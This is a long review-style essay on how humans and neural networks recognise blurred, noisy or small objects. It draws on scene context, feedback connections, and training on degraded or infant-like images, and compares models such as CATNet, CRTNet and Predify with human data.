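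A reviewer of *Causal neural mechanisms of context-based object recognition* suggested that people might have identified the object from the scene and the object's size, without the scene clarifying any of the object's features. A pixelated object still has a visible size, and a thing of that size on a runway is probably an aeroplane. The reviewer would have liked a condition with a plain shape, such as a circle, in place of the object. Wischnewski and Peelen also suggest testing whether size is what matters.

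Rutkowska used the same technique to test whether objects influence how people perceive unclear scenes. Disrupting the object area made people worse at classifying these scenes, but the experiment couldn't establish when the area was needed. It is therefore still uncertain whether objects affect scene perception through the same mechanism by which scenes affect object perception.

### Feedback connections and hard pictures

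Feedback connections from later stages of the visual system to earlier ones are nearly as dense as the forward connections, according to Wyatte, Jilk and O'Reilly (2014), in *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*.

They explain how feedback could help with the example of a bicycle hidden except for its wheels:

1. The wheels activate some of the cells in a late stage that respond to bicycles, but not all of them.
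2. Feedback from those cells activates cells in earlier stages that respond to things usually found with wheels, such as handlebars and a saddle, although neither is visible.
3. The extra activity travels forward again and strengthens the response to a bicycle.

After a few rounds, the late stage responds almost as if the whole bicycle were visible. This is the same kind of process as a scene clarifying an object, except that the information comes from another part of the object.

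Experiments on monkeys support parts of this account. Cells in a late stage of the visual system still respond selectively to partly hidden objects, but about 50 milliseconds later than to fully visible ones. In another experiment, researchers used cooling to temporarily shut down a small region that sends feedback to earlier ones. The earlier regions then responded much more weakly to moving bars on a screen, especially when the bars had low contrast.

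Wyatte and colleagues also describe their own experiment, in which people saw objects followed by a mask. The mask did little harm when the object was clear, but much more when it was mostly hidden or had low contrast. The explanation is that the early stages are already processing the mask when feedback about the object reaches them, so the feedback no longer matches what they are processing.

Kar and colleagues (2019) looked for pictures that need this extra processing without deciding in advance what would make them hard. They tested 88 people, two monkeys and AlexNet on 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, dogs and chairs. The monkeys easily identified the object in 266 pictures that AlexNet usually got wrong. Another 149 pictures were about equally easy for the monkeys and AlexNet.

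They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the main pathway for recognising objects. Every 10 milliseconds, they measured how well a simple classifier could identify the object from the activity at those sites. The classifier typically reached the monkeys' own accuracy 115 milliseconds after an easy picture appeared, and 145 milliseconds after a picture that AlexNet got wrong. People also took 25 milliseconds longer on average to respond to the pictures that AlexNet got wrong.

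The cells began responding to both sets at the same time, so the delay didn't come from the signal arriving late. The delay also occurred when the monkeys viewed the pictures without a task. AlexNet and similar networks predicted about half of the variation in the cells' early activity, but less than a fifth of the variation in their later activity, by which time many of the hard pictures had been solved.

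This is good evidence that hard pictures need extra processing, but weaker evidence that the processing has to be feedback. Very deep networks without feedback predicted the late activity better than AlexNet did, and so did shallower networks with loops. More layers can apparently do some of the same processing as repeated passes through fewer layers. Rutkowska's results also suggest that feedback may not be necessary, because a network without it classified unclear scenes containing a helpful object about as accurately as people did, with no significant difference.

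*Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates*, from Neuroscience News, reports more direct evidence from later work on monkeys. Kar and DiCarlo concluded that robust recognition needs fast signals through the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

### Recovery takes time

People can continue to recover an object after the picture has disappeared. In the stimulation experiment, each picture was shown for only 33 milliseconds, but disrupting the object area more than 200 milliseconds after it disappeared still made people worse at the task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, people did about as well when they saw a picture for 50 milliseconds as when they saw it for 200, as long as nothing was shown afterwards.

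A scene can help people identify an object even when they see the scene first. When people saw the scene without the object and then the object without the scene, seeing the scene for 25 milliseconds was enough to help. At 100 milliseconds, the scene helped people identify small objects as much as it did when both appeared together. People usually look at one place for about 200 milliseconds before moving their eyes, so one glance at a room can help them identify a small object in their next glance.

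A new picture shown too soon can interrupt the process. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a mask shown after 50 to 100 milliseconds reduced the benefit of the scene but made no difference to objects shown alone. A mask shown after 200 milliseconds did not reduce the benefit.

Brain recordings suggest that recognition also takes longer when the first signals are cut short. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports an experiment with rapid streams of pictures. When each picture appeared more briefly, the first wave of brain activity peaked earlier, but information about the object's category emerged later.

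The masks in the model-vs-human benchmark also appear after 200 milliseconds. If they work like those of Zhang and colleagues, they come too late to stop people from using whatever background the photographs contain. The masks that followed Elsayed and colleagues' altered cats and dogs came much sooner, which probably left people less time to use the surroundings. That fits the idea that feedback protects people who have longer to look, but it isn't a direct test, because the alterations covered the surroundings as well as the animal.

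## Training on degraded pictures

People may tolerate blur and noise because of feedback and other features of the brain's design, or simply because they have spent years looking at poor images. Experimenters can use networks to test how much such practice can help, because they can choose every picture a network learns from.

### Good at one distortion, helpless at the next

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) compared people with three ordinary networks on twelve kinds of distortion. In 82,880 trials, people did better than the networks on nearly all twelve distortions. The researchers then trained a series of ResNet-50s from scratch to recognise 16 everyday classes, training each network on a different distortion at the same range of strengths as in the test.

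These specialised networks were far more accurate than people on the type of distortion they were trained on. Fine-tuning had closed only part of the gap between networks and people in Dodge and Karam's dog-breed experiment, but this result shows that a standard architecture can learn to classify badly degraded pictures if it is trained on enough of them.

Training on one distortion helped only slightly with a few others and made the networks worse at some. The clearest example is that networks trained on uniform noise did little better than chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa, even though the two look much alike to a person. Uniform noise adds a random amount, drawn evenly from a fixed range, to every pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels completely black or white and leaves the rest unchanged.

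More variety in training didn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on every distortion in this part of the study except one of the two noises. Both networks did well on all eight kinds of picture they had trained on, but accuracy on the missing noise was only 11% to 14%. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%. (Nobody tested people on salt-and-pepper noise, though informal comparisons suggested that they would do about as well as on uniform noise.)

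Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise may require different methods. When a fifth of the pixels are black or white, a network can learn to ignore extreme values and use the intact pixels between them. Uniform noise alters every pixel, so the network has to average neighbouring pixels instead. This could explain why training on salt-and-pepper noise transfers poorly to uniform noise. It explains the reverse less well, because averaging should also reduce salt-and-pepper noise.

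### Mixing blurred and sharp pictures

Blur seems to be a more useful distortion to train on. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained each of eight convolutional network designs on ImageNet's 1,000 classes in three ways, one of which used only sharp pictures.

A second version was trained on a weak mixture, based on measurements of how often things are out of focus when people walk around, order coffee or make a sandwich. About 69% of its pictures were sharp, 21% had a blur of σ = 1 pixel, and about 10% had a blur of 2 to 5 pixels. The last version was trained on a strong mixture, with equal shares of sharp pictures and pictures blurred with σ = 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels. This mixture roughly imitates the loss of detail away from the centre of a person's gaze. The strongest blur more than halves the contrast of stripes that repeat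 every 40 pixels.

The strong mixture made the networks choose shape over texture more than 60% of the time on the hybrid pictures, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. The weak mixture shifted their choices only slightly. People choose shape about 96% of the time.

Blur training also improved accuracy on 14 of the 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C. The strong mixture helped with every kind of blur, four kinds of pixel noise and JPEG compression, but not with low contrast, fog, frost or snow. It also gave some protection against adversarial attacks, though far less than adversarial training does. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one brightness step, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 19.6%.

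Blur training probably helps with noise because it makes the networks rely on lower spatial frequencies. Pixel noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, while photographs have most of their contrast in the low ones, so noise does the least damage to coarse detail. Fog and low contrast weaken coarse and fine detail alike, which would explain why the strong mixture didn't help with them.

Jang and Tong present their results as evidence against the claim that training on one distortion doesn't help with others. Their results conflict less with the 2018 experiment than they seem to. In that experiment, a network trained on blur still failed on uniform noise, but the test was severe. It cut the picture's contrast to 30%, then changed each pixel by up to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the noise covered more than twice the picture's own range of brightness. ImageNet-C includes much milder noise,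 on pictures with normal contrast. Blur training can give a network some tolerance of noise without giving it enough for the 2018 test.

How badly the training pictures are degraded also matters. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained two network designs on blur, on two kinds of noise, or on snow, fog and rain. They also measured how much blur or noise 20 people per condition could tolerate, using 800 pictures that started out unrecognisable and gradually became clearer. Blur training gave the broadest gains, improving tolerance of both blur and noise. Noise training helped a lot with noise and a little with blur, and weather training helped noticeably less. But networks trained on mild noise did about as poorly as those trained on weather, so the weather pictures may not have been degraded enough. The noise-trained networks came closest to people's tolerance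 levels, which suggests that training on noise, as well as blur, can make networks more human-like.

### Closer to brain responses

Jang and Tong also tested whether blur training made the networks better models of the brain. For each pair of pictures, they measured how similar the brain's two responses were, and how similar the two responses of each network layer were. A network matches the brain better the more closely these similarities agree across pairs. In fMRI recordings from ten people, the blur-trained networks matched both early visual areas and later, object-related areas better than the sharp-trained ones did. In recordings from another eight people, who saw objects in noise, the strong mixture again gave the better match.

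The benefit was more limited for recordings from individual cells in monkeys. The strong mixture improved predictions in the first two areas of visual cortex, but blur training made no difference in two later areas, including the inferior temporal cortex. The gains were fairly consistent across the eight designs, with the average improvement 1.4 times the standard deviation of the improvements in the first area and 1.9 times in the second.

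Blur-trained networks matched the brain better partly because they were worse than sharp-trained networks at telling objects apart by fine detail alone. When pictures contained only fine detail, sharp-trained networks told the objects apart easily, but people's early visual areas responded to different objects in much the same way.

In the same study, CORnet-S, the network with internal loops, gained no more from blur training than a similar network with extra layers instead of loops. The benefit evidently doesn't depend on that kind of feedback. Blur training also made three vision transformers more robust and more reliant on shape.

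### Starting blurred, as infants do

A newborn's vision is about 20/400 and approaches adult sharpness within the first year. Some researchers think this blurry start is useful because it makes the visual system combine information over large areas before fine detail becomes available. Part of the evidence comes from people born with dense cataracts that doctors removed at 2 to 12 months. They went straight from almost no vision to sharp vision through artificial lenses, and years later they still had trouble noticing changes in the arrangement of facial features.

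Vogelsang and colleagues imitated this development in 2018 by training a network on blurred faces and then on clearer ones. The network could still recognise blurred faces afterwards. Jang and Tong repeated the experiment with faces and also tried it with objects in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence* (2021). They trained one AlexNet on the faces of 395 celebrities and another on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, reducing the blur from σ = 8 pixels to 4, 2, 1 and finally 0.

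The face network remained tolerant of blur through the end of training and came close to human accuracy on blurred faces, but the object network lost tolerance at each stage. After training with σ = 8, the object network classified 19.2% of pictures with that blur correctly. After the next stage, with σ = 4, its accuracy at σ = 8 was 0.37%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. By the end, it handled blur hardly better than a network trained only on sharp pictures.

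Jang and Tong attribute the difference to how much each network still had to learn. The face network was already near its maximum accuracy at σ = 4, so training on sharper pictures changed it little. The object network kept improving as finer detail appeared, and overwrote what it had learned from coarse detail. A larger network, VGG-19, behaved the same way. Training on only dog breeds or only bird species didn't prevent the loss, so the difference isn't simply that faces require finer distinctions than everyday classes do.

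Even the benefit for faces is uncertain. Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) ran their own simulations and found no advantage in starting with low acuity.

### One schedule, step by step

If sharp pictures make a network forget blurred ones, the obvious remedy is to keep showing it some blurred ones. Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, built this into a schedule for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide. Training lasts 200 epochs, each of which is one pass through the training pictures:

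1. For the first 13 epochs, every picture has a blur of σ = 2 pixels. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, a quarter of the picture's width, keep about 29% of their contrast.
2. For the next 27 epochs, the main blur is σ = 1, but some pictures still get σ = 2. The program chooses between them at random, in proportion to the lengths of the two stages. The chance of σ = 2 is therefore 13/40, or 32.5%.
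3. For the last 160 epochs, 80% of the pictures are sharp, 13.5% have σ = 1 and 6.5% have σ = 2.

The labels never change, and the network otherwise trains as usual. Over the whole schedule, 36% of the pictures it trains on are blurred.

The table compares this schedule with some alternatives, all using ResNet-18. It gives the percentage of errors on sharp pictures and the average over 15 corruptions, which include some kinds of blur but not Gaussian blur.

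| Training | Sharp pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp only | 5.4 | 24.6 |
| Blurred to sharp, with reminders | 6.6 | 17.6 |
| 20% blurred throughout | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Blurred for 20 epochs, then sharp only | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| Sharp to blurred | 15.0 | 36.0 |
| Blurred only | 67.7 | 68.2 |

The infant-like schedule removed more than a quarter of the errors on corrupted pictures. But blurring a fifth of the pictures throughout training, in no particular order, did almost as well, with an error rate only 0.4 points higher. That difference could easily be chance, because Raj and colleagues separately report that three runs of the infant-like schedule averaged 18.8% errors, rather than the 17.6% used in this comparison. The two methods also used different amounts of blur, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

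Raj and colleagues attribute the poor result for "blurred, then sharp only" to forgetting. Forgetting could explain errors on blurred pictures, but not why the network got a fifth of the sharp ones wrong after 180 epochs of seeing only sharp pictures. Achille and colleagues reported in 2018 that blur early in training can cause a lasting loss of accuracy. That finding fits the errors on sharp pictures better, but it doesn't fit the object network in the 2021 experiment, which ended up much like one trained on sharp pictures alone.

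The schedule worked less well on larger photographs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reduced ResNet-50's error rate on corrupted pictures from 51.9% to 49.0%, but raised its error rate on sharp ones from 11.0% to 16.0%.

Other experiments also favour mixing blurred and sharp pictures over showing them in sequence. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that networks trained on a mixture tolerated the widest range of blur, while going from blurred to sharp brought little benefit. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* describes a study by Avberšek and colleagues in which starting with blurred pictures helped, but only if blurred pictures stayed in the training set afterwards.

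### Adding contrast and colour

Infants also see less contrast and less colour than adults. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) turns measurements of acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25 into a training schedule. In one version, each epoch stands for two months of life.

The pictures start out blurred and grey, then become sharper and gain colour as the simulated child's eyesight improves. To imitate poor contrast vision, a program splits each picture into stripe patterns of different frequencies, deletes those too faint to see at the simulated age, and adds the rest back together. The cut-off falls as the simulated child grows older.

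A ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million sharp pictures chose shape 34% of the time and classified 63.0% of ordinary test pictures correctly. One version of the schedule raised shape choices to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A version with stronger early limits raised shape choices to 83% but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and another reached 90%, close to the rate for people. Lu and colleagues tried many settings on a smaller collection of pictures, picked these versions for their balance of shape and accuracy, and then used the same settings on the larger collection without further tuning.

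The schedule also improved robustness. Under the strongest noise, blur and weather effects, the 83% version was about twice as accurate as the network trained on sharp pictures. Its accuracy on blurred objects and faces roughly followed people's.

Contrast affected shape choices more than blur did. Networks trained with changing contrast made 73% shape choices, compared with 41% for blur alone and 44% for blur and colour together. Training with all three limits gave 85%. Each figure comes from one network, but the differences are large.

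The two schedules used blur very differently, which may explain why blur alone gave 41% here but 60% or more in Jang and Tong's work. Strong blur disappears early in the infant-like schedule because infants' eyesight sharpens quickly, while four-fifths of the pictures in the strong mixture were blurred throughout training. Contrast vision matures more slowly. In most photographs the weakest stripe patterns are the finest ones, so deleting weak patterns also removes a lot of fine detail, even after the blur has gone. Some of the advantage of limiting contrast may therefore come from how long the limit lasts. That duration could also explain why these networks kept their preference for shape when the 2021 object network forgot how to handle blur.

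Lu and colleagues found a benefit from order. When they shuffled the order of the simulated ages, the network was trained on the same range of limits but chose shape less often, especially in the middle and later parts of training. This is better evidence that order matters than the 0.4-point difference on CIFAR-10, although it concerns shape rather than accuracy on damaged pictures.

### Where tolerance of blur comes from

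Jang's ecological vision hypothesis, that people become robust by often encountering poor images, fits the blur-training results well. It doesn't depend on infancy, because adults also see blur. They see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, and objects much nearer or farther than the one they are looking at are out of focus. This lifelong mix of blurred and sharp images is more like the strong mixture than like a schedule that ends with only sharp pictures.

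Adults can also improve with practice. In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* (Jang and Tong, 2025), 20 people practised on 800 noisy photographs over four sessions and could then recognise new objects in heavier noise than they could before training. In a second experiment, 16 people practised only on animals and another 16 only on objects such as teapots and sofas. Each group improved only on the category it had practised.

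Ordinary networks given the same practice improved on both kinds of noise, though more on the one they had practised. When the experimenters first trained the networks on moderate noise until they were about as accurate as people, further practice helped only with the practised kind, as it had in people. Jang and Tong take this as a sign that people have already learned a general tolerance of noise from everyday life, but a visual system born with this tolerance would presumably show the same pattern.

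A network might learn the same tolerance without special training if it sees enough pictures from the web, since very large web collections already contain many blurred and noisy ones. The best web-trained models do match people's accuracy on many blurred pictures, and they are well ahead of people on some of LAION-C's artificial distortions.

But web training doesn't always work. The smaller CLIP model got three-quarters of defocused photographs wrong, and Wolff and colleagues had to blur a large CLIP model's test pictures before it classified them by shape as often as people do. The review *What do visual neural networks learn* (2025) concludes that networks learn simple cues that work extremely well on internet pictures but fail on many others that people find easy. People tend not to post their worst photographs online, so severe blur is probably rarer in a web collection than in what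 a person sees in a day.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by training the same network on three versions of one web collection. The first would keep its natural share of blurred pictures, the second would replace them with sharp ones, and the third would add extra blur in the proportions that people experience. All three should be the same size, because larger collections help for reasons unrelated to blur.

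If web pictures already contain enough blur, replacing the blurred ones should make the network worse on blurred tests, and adding more should change little. The ecological hypothesis predicts that adding blurred pictures would still help, and would also make the network rely more on shape and make mistakes more like people's. If replacing the blurred pictures made no difference, neither explanation would seem right, and the variety of web pictures would be a better one.

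### Tolerating blur without using context

Training on blurred pictures mainly teaches a network to use the evidence that remains in the part of the picture showing an animal. For example, it can stop a network from treating missing fur as evidence against a cat. But if the blur has left too little detail to identify the animal, the network can do better only by using something outside it, such as a dog's lead or an earlier video frame.

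These blur-training experiments can't show whether the networks used context in this way, because nobody tested the same blurred object with and without its scene. The experimenters generally blurred the whole picture, so some networks may have become better at recognising blurred lawns and living rooms as well as blurred animals. The networks also trained on ordinary single labels, which tend to make their answers overconfident and hard for context to change.

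A test by Lu and colleagues suggests that training on infant-like images can make a network give less weight to the scene around an object. The test uses pictures in which parts of a scene are arranged to form the shape of an unrelated object. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape 8.7% of the time, and the version with the strongest shape bias identified it 36.2% of the time. That version identified the scene in only 20% of the pictures, compared with about 60% for other models. Giving the scene less weight helps when the scene is unrelated to the object, but it could hurt when a small blurred animal is recognisable only from its surroundings.

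## Training networks to use context

Networks can learn to identify an unclear object from its surroundings. Several networks trained on ordinary photographs correctly name very small objects a few times as often when the image includes the surrounding scene. It is harder to show that these networks use the scene to correct a doubtful identification rather than just naming an object that usually appears there.

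*Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 265 publications and distinguishes between prior knowledge (a lion is unlikely in a city street), local context (the keyboard beside a monitor) and global context (the whole scene). The review recommends combining global context with local context, because global context alone can confuse a program, since a dog can be in a park or a bedroom.

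### Telling correction from habit

A network that adjusts its use of context should depend less on the scene as the object gets clearer, as the ideal observer does, while one with a fixed bias depends on the scene just as much even when the object is perfectly sharp. An experimenter can distinguish the two by independently varying how clear the object is and how well the scene matches it. The table gives invented accuracies, in percent, for three networks.

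| | Blurred object, matching scene | Blurred object, wrong scene | Clear object, matching scene | Clear object, wrong scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects from context | 90 | 20 | 99 | 95 |
| Answers from habit | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Ignores the scene | 55 | 55 | 98 | 98 |

Correction and habit look almost the same when objects are blurred, but the last column shows the difference between them. The 20% isn't a defect, as the example of the blurred cats on leads showed.

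The test needs controls. The same objects must appear in both matching and wrong scenes, because otherwise errors caused by hard-to-name objects could be mistaken for an effect of the wrong scene. The experimenter should also show each scene with the object removed, to count how many objects can be named correctly from the scene alone. If the network picks from a list, the list should include several objects that suit the scene, such as a kettle and a toaster for a kitchen.

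### CATNet

Zhang and colleagues built a network called CATNet to do the task they had given people, which was to name the object inside a box. It works like this:

1. CATNet receives the whole photograph and a crop of the object. It enlarges the crop to the same size as the photograph, 400 by 400 pixels.
2. A convolutional network, VGG16, turns each of the two pictures into a list of features for every location.
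3. An attention step gives every location a weight, based on its features and on the current contents of a memory. Adding up the weighted features gives one summary of the scene and one of the object.
4. The memory combines both summaries with what it already holds, and the network outputs a probability for each of 55 classes.
5. The updated memory changes the attention weights, and the network repeats the last two steps, up to eight times in all.

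If $a_i$ stands for the features at location $i$ and $s_i$ for the score that location gets, the summary is roughly

$$z=\sum_i \alpha_i a_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

These weights come from a softmax over locations in the picture instead of classes. CATNet also learns a second factor that can reduce a location's weight further. For a grey speck on a desk, a high weight on the keyboard next to it would add information about the keyboard to the summary and make "mouse" more likely.

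Zhang and colleagues trained CATNet only on ordinary photographs with their original scenes, then tested it on the blurred, shuffled and pasted versions. Its accuracy rose and fell across conditions much as people's did, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.95. For example, moderately blurring the scene had little effect on accuracy, and a mismatched scene was worse than no scene.

The full scene multiplied CATNet's accuracy on the smallest objects by 2.5, and people's by 4.7. On the largest objects, it multiplied CATNet's accuracy by 1.05 and people's by 1.1. CATNet therefore uses the scene mostly for small objects, as it should, but apparently gains less from it than people do.

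The 2.5-fold figure is unreliable, though. In a table that members of the same group published a year later, CATNet's accuracy on the smallest objects rises from 6.1% without the scene to 37.5% with it, a sixfold gain. People's accuracy rises from 10.1% to 56.0%, a 5.5-fold gain. When the starting accuracy is this low, a few points change the ratio a lot. If CATNet had scored 15% without the scene, the same 37.5% would have been a 2.5-fold gain. The gain in percentage points is a better guide, and it is still larger for people, at 46 points compared with 31 for CATNet.

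People also had a harder task in one respect, because they could type any word while CATNet chose among 55 classes.

### Which parts of CATNet mattered

Zhang and colleagues started from plain VGG16 and added parts one at a time. VGG16 alone performed close to chance because its input did not indicate which object to name. Marking the object's position helped, but accuracy stayed well below CATNet's. Attention improved accuracy greatly, and the separate object stream and the memory each improved it further.

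CATNet's repeated steps do not seem to have improved its accuracy, which was the same after two, four and eight steps. The experimenters used these step counts to imitate viewing times of 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds. The memory may have helped because it added weights to the network, or because it combined the object and scene well on the first pass.

The way CATNet trained probably explains this. Its loss adds up the error at every step:

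$$L=\sum_{t=1}^{8}-\ln p_t(\text{correct label}).$$

CATNet learned to use context, but it didn't learn to revise its answers. The training loss penalizes a wrong answer at step one as much as a wrong answer at step eight, so it pushes the network to get the label right immediately and doesn't reward it for starting with low confidence and then improving.

### A successor that weighs its own confidence

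Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, replaced the repeated steps with a design called CRTNet. CRTNet also takes the crop and the whole picture, but uses a separate network for each. The object's features then pass through six layers of attention, each of which draws information from 49 locations in the scene.

CRTNet makes two predictions. One, $y_{\text{object}}$, uses the crop alone, and the other, $y_{\text{both}}$, uses the crop and the scene. A small extra network looks at the crop's features and outputs a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1. The final answer is a weighted average:

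$$y=p\,y_{\text{object}}+(1-p)\,y_{\text{both}}.$$

For a blurred cat on a lead, the crop alone might give a 60% probability of cat, and the crop and scene together 14%. If $p$, the weight on the crop-only prediction, is 0.2, the final probability of cat is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.14, or about 23%. For a sharp cat, the crop alone might give 99% and $p$ might be 0.95. Even if the crop and scene together give only 60%, the final probability is about 97%.

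CRTNet works much like the ideal observer, except that the ideal observer gets the right balance from the probabilities themselves, without a separate confidence estimate. CRTNet needs that estimate because, as the fog experiments showed, a network's probabilities can stay high when the evidence is gone. The extra network that estimates confidence could fail in the same way, since it also learns from ordinary photographs.

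The table shows percent accuracy on the photographs from the human experiments. For the "matching" and "wrong" scenes, the experimenters pasted the object into other photographs.

| | No scene | Original scene | Matching scene | Wrong scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest objects: people | 10.1 | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
| Smallest objects: CATNet | 6.1 | 37.5 | 29.2 | 3.6 |
| Smallest objects: CRTNet | 17.4 | 50.2 | 43.9 | 10.6 |
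| Largest objects: people | 77.4 | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 |
| Largest objects: CATNet | 74.8 | 81.8 | 78.9 | 47.6 |
| Largest objects: CRTNet | 83.0 | 92.9 | 87.7 | 66.4 |

CRTNet scores higher than people on everything except the smallest objects in their original scenes. It gets 50.2% of those right, compared with 13.1% for a plain convolutional network given only the crop, so its accuracy on them depends on the scene.

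This experiment meets most of the test, with size standing in for clarity. The experimenters pasted the same objects into matching and wrong scenes, so the comparison between those two columns is fair. Differences in accuracy are hard to compare across sizes, because someone who gets only 10% right has little to lose. Odds get around this. Dividing the odds of a right answer in a matching scene by the odds in a wrong one gives the following, from the smallest of the four sizes to the largest:

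| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| CATNet | 11.0 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| CRTNet | 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 3.6 |

A value of 1 would mean that the scene made no difference. Both networks depend less on the scene when the object is large, which suggests that they don't simply use it regardless of need. But at every size they depend on it at least about twice as much as people do. CRTNet's confidence mechanism seems to have made it less dependent on the scene than CATNet. Oddly, CRTNet's value hardly changes over the first three sizes, although its accuracy without the scene rises from 17% to 77%.

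CRTNet probably still guesses some of the smallest objects from the scene. A scene counted as matching if it came from a photograph of the same class of object, so a network could answer "mouse" whenever it saw a desk and often be right. When a matching scene replaced the original, CRTNet's accuracy fell by only 6 points, while people's fell by 37, perhaps because the flaws in the pasted pictures affected people more. Nobody tested the scenes with the object removed, so we don't know how often the network guessed.

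### Mugs in mid-air

Pasting is crude, so Bomatter and colleagues also made 15,773 pictures with software that simulates furnished apartments. They could leave an object where it belonged, lift it into the air, put it in an unlikely place, enlarge it to up to four times its size, or replace everything around it with grey or noise. Four hundred people named objects in these pictures.

People named objects more easily in their usual place than on a grey background, particularly when the objects were small. Small objects floating in an unlikely place were much harder to name than small objects on grey. Enlarging an object also made people worse at naming it, even though they could see it better.

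In the simulated rooms, normal surroundings improved CRTNet's accuracy by only 4 points, compared with more than 30 for the smallest objects in the photographs. CRTNet had trained on photographs, so part of what it had learned about scenes may not carry over to simulated rooms. For small objects, it did worse with every unusual arrangement than with no scene at all.

CRTNet's pattern of accuracy across 12 conditions correlated with people's at 0.89, well above CATNet's 0.36. But a version of CRTNet that answered from the object prediction alone also scored 0.89. Correlations of this kind, including CATNet's high ones in the earlier experiments, partly reflect which objects are easy to see, so they are weak evidence that a network uses context as people do.

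### Networks with feedback

CATNet and CRTNet receive the scene as a separate input. Another approach adds feedback connections to an ordinary network, so that later layers' interpretation of the whole picture can change the activity in earlier layers. A brain might use this process to fill in a half-hidden bicycle.

*Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) adds feedback to two networks already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. The feedback is based on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that each stage of the visual system predicts the activity of the stage below, and that errors in the prediction correct the stage above.

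A picture first goes through the network as usual. Let $e_n$ be the resulting activity in layer $n$, and $d_n$ the prediction of that activity by the layer above. Each further step then updates every layer:

$$e_n(t+1)=\beta\,F_n\big(e_{n-1}(t+1)\big)+\lambda\,d_n(t)+(1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n(t)-\alpha\,\nabla\epsilon_{n-1}(t).$$

The first term is the normal forward signal, where $F_n$ is the layer's ordinary computation. The second is the prediction from the layer above, and the third keeps some of the old activity. The last term changes the layer's activity to make its prediction of the layer below more accurate, where $\epsilon_{n-1}$ is the mean squared error of that prediction. The standard settings were $\beta=0.8$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$.

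Suppose noise has reduced a feature for pointed ears to 0.2, but the layer above has enough evidence of a cat to predict 1.0. Leaving out the small last term, the next value is

$$0.8\times0.2+0.1\times1.0+0.1\times0.2=0.28.$$

If the forward signal and the prediction stay the same, the feature settles at about 0.29. The feedback shifts the network slightly towards "cat" but doesn't override the picture.

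The experimenters kept the forward weights fixed and trained the feedback weights to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above, using sharp pictures without labels. The table gives accuracy in percent before the first feedback step and after 15 steps.

| Noise level | VGG16 before | VGG16 after | EfficientNetB0 before | EfficientNetB0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 71.5 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
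| 0.5 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| 0.75 | 16.7 | 18.5 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 1.0 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 17.0 | 23.6 |

The feedback steps corrected some answers and moved the activity in every layer closer to what the sharp picture would have produced, even though the feedback was never trained on noise. But the gains were small compared with those from training on noisy pictures, and EfficientNetB0 lost accuracy when there was little or no noise. On ImageNet-C, the standard settings helped with several kinds of noise, but the average over all 19 corruptions improved only after the experimenters tuned the settings on noisy pictures.

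Feedback also made adversarial attacks succeed somewhat less often, but it was far weaker than the best defences. This is only mild evidence that feedback is what protects people who have time to look.

### Extra steps or extra parameters

Before the first feedback step, each of these networks gives exactly the same answers as the original, so the improvement must come from running the feedback steps. But these steps use additional weights, and a larger network without feedback might have improved as much.

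Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) tested whether feedback helps only because it makes a network larger, in *On the role of feedback in visual processing*. They added feedback to a small network with three convolutional layers and compared it with networks without feedback that had larger filters, more features or more layers. The networks with feedback were more accurate under both kinds of noise tested, at every strength, so size alone doesn't explain the benefit.

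The comparison wasn't quite even, because the balance of the update rule was tuned separately for each kind and strength of noise, while the ordinary networks had learned only from sharp pictures. The few tuned numbers can't hold much information, but they can set how much weight the network gives its input, which is useful in heavy noise.

The tuning mattered a lot in deeper networks. A ResNet-18 made consistent but marginal gains when one set of values was used for the whole network. With a separate set for each block of layers, it gained about 6 points at the strongest corruption, and EfficientNetB0 gained more than 15 or 20 points, depending on the noise. Choksi and colleagues report trouble finding one set for ResNets that worked for every kind of noise.

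The best weight for the feedback rose with the noise, mostly in the early layers, which is consistent with an ideal observer. However, the tuning procedure set this weight for a whole collection of equally noisy pictures, and in practice the noise level of the next picture isn't known in advance. CRTNet, by contrast, estimates its confidence separately for each picture.

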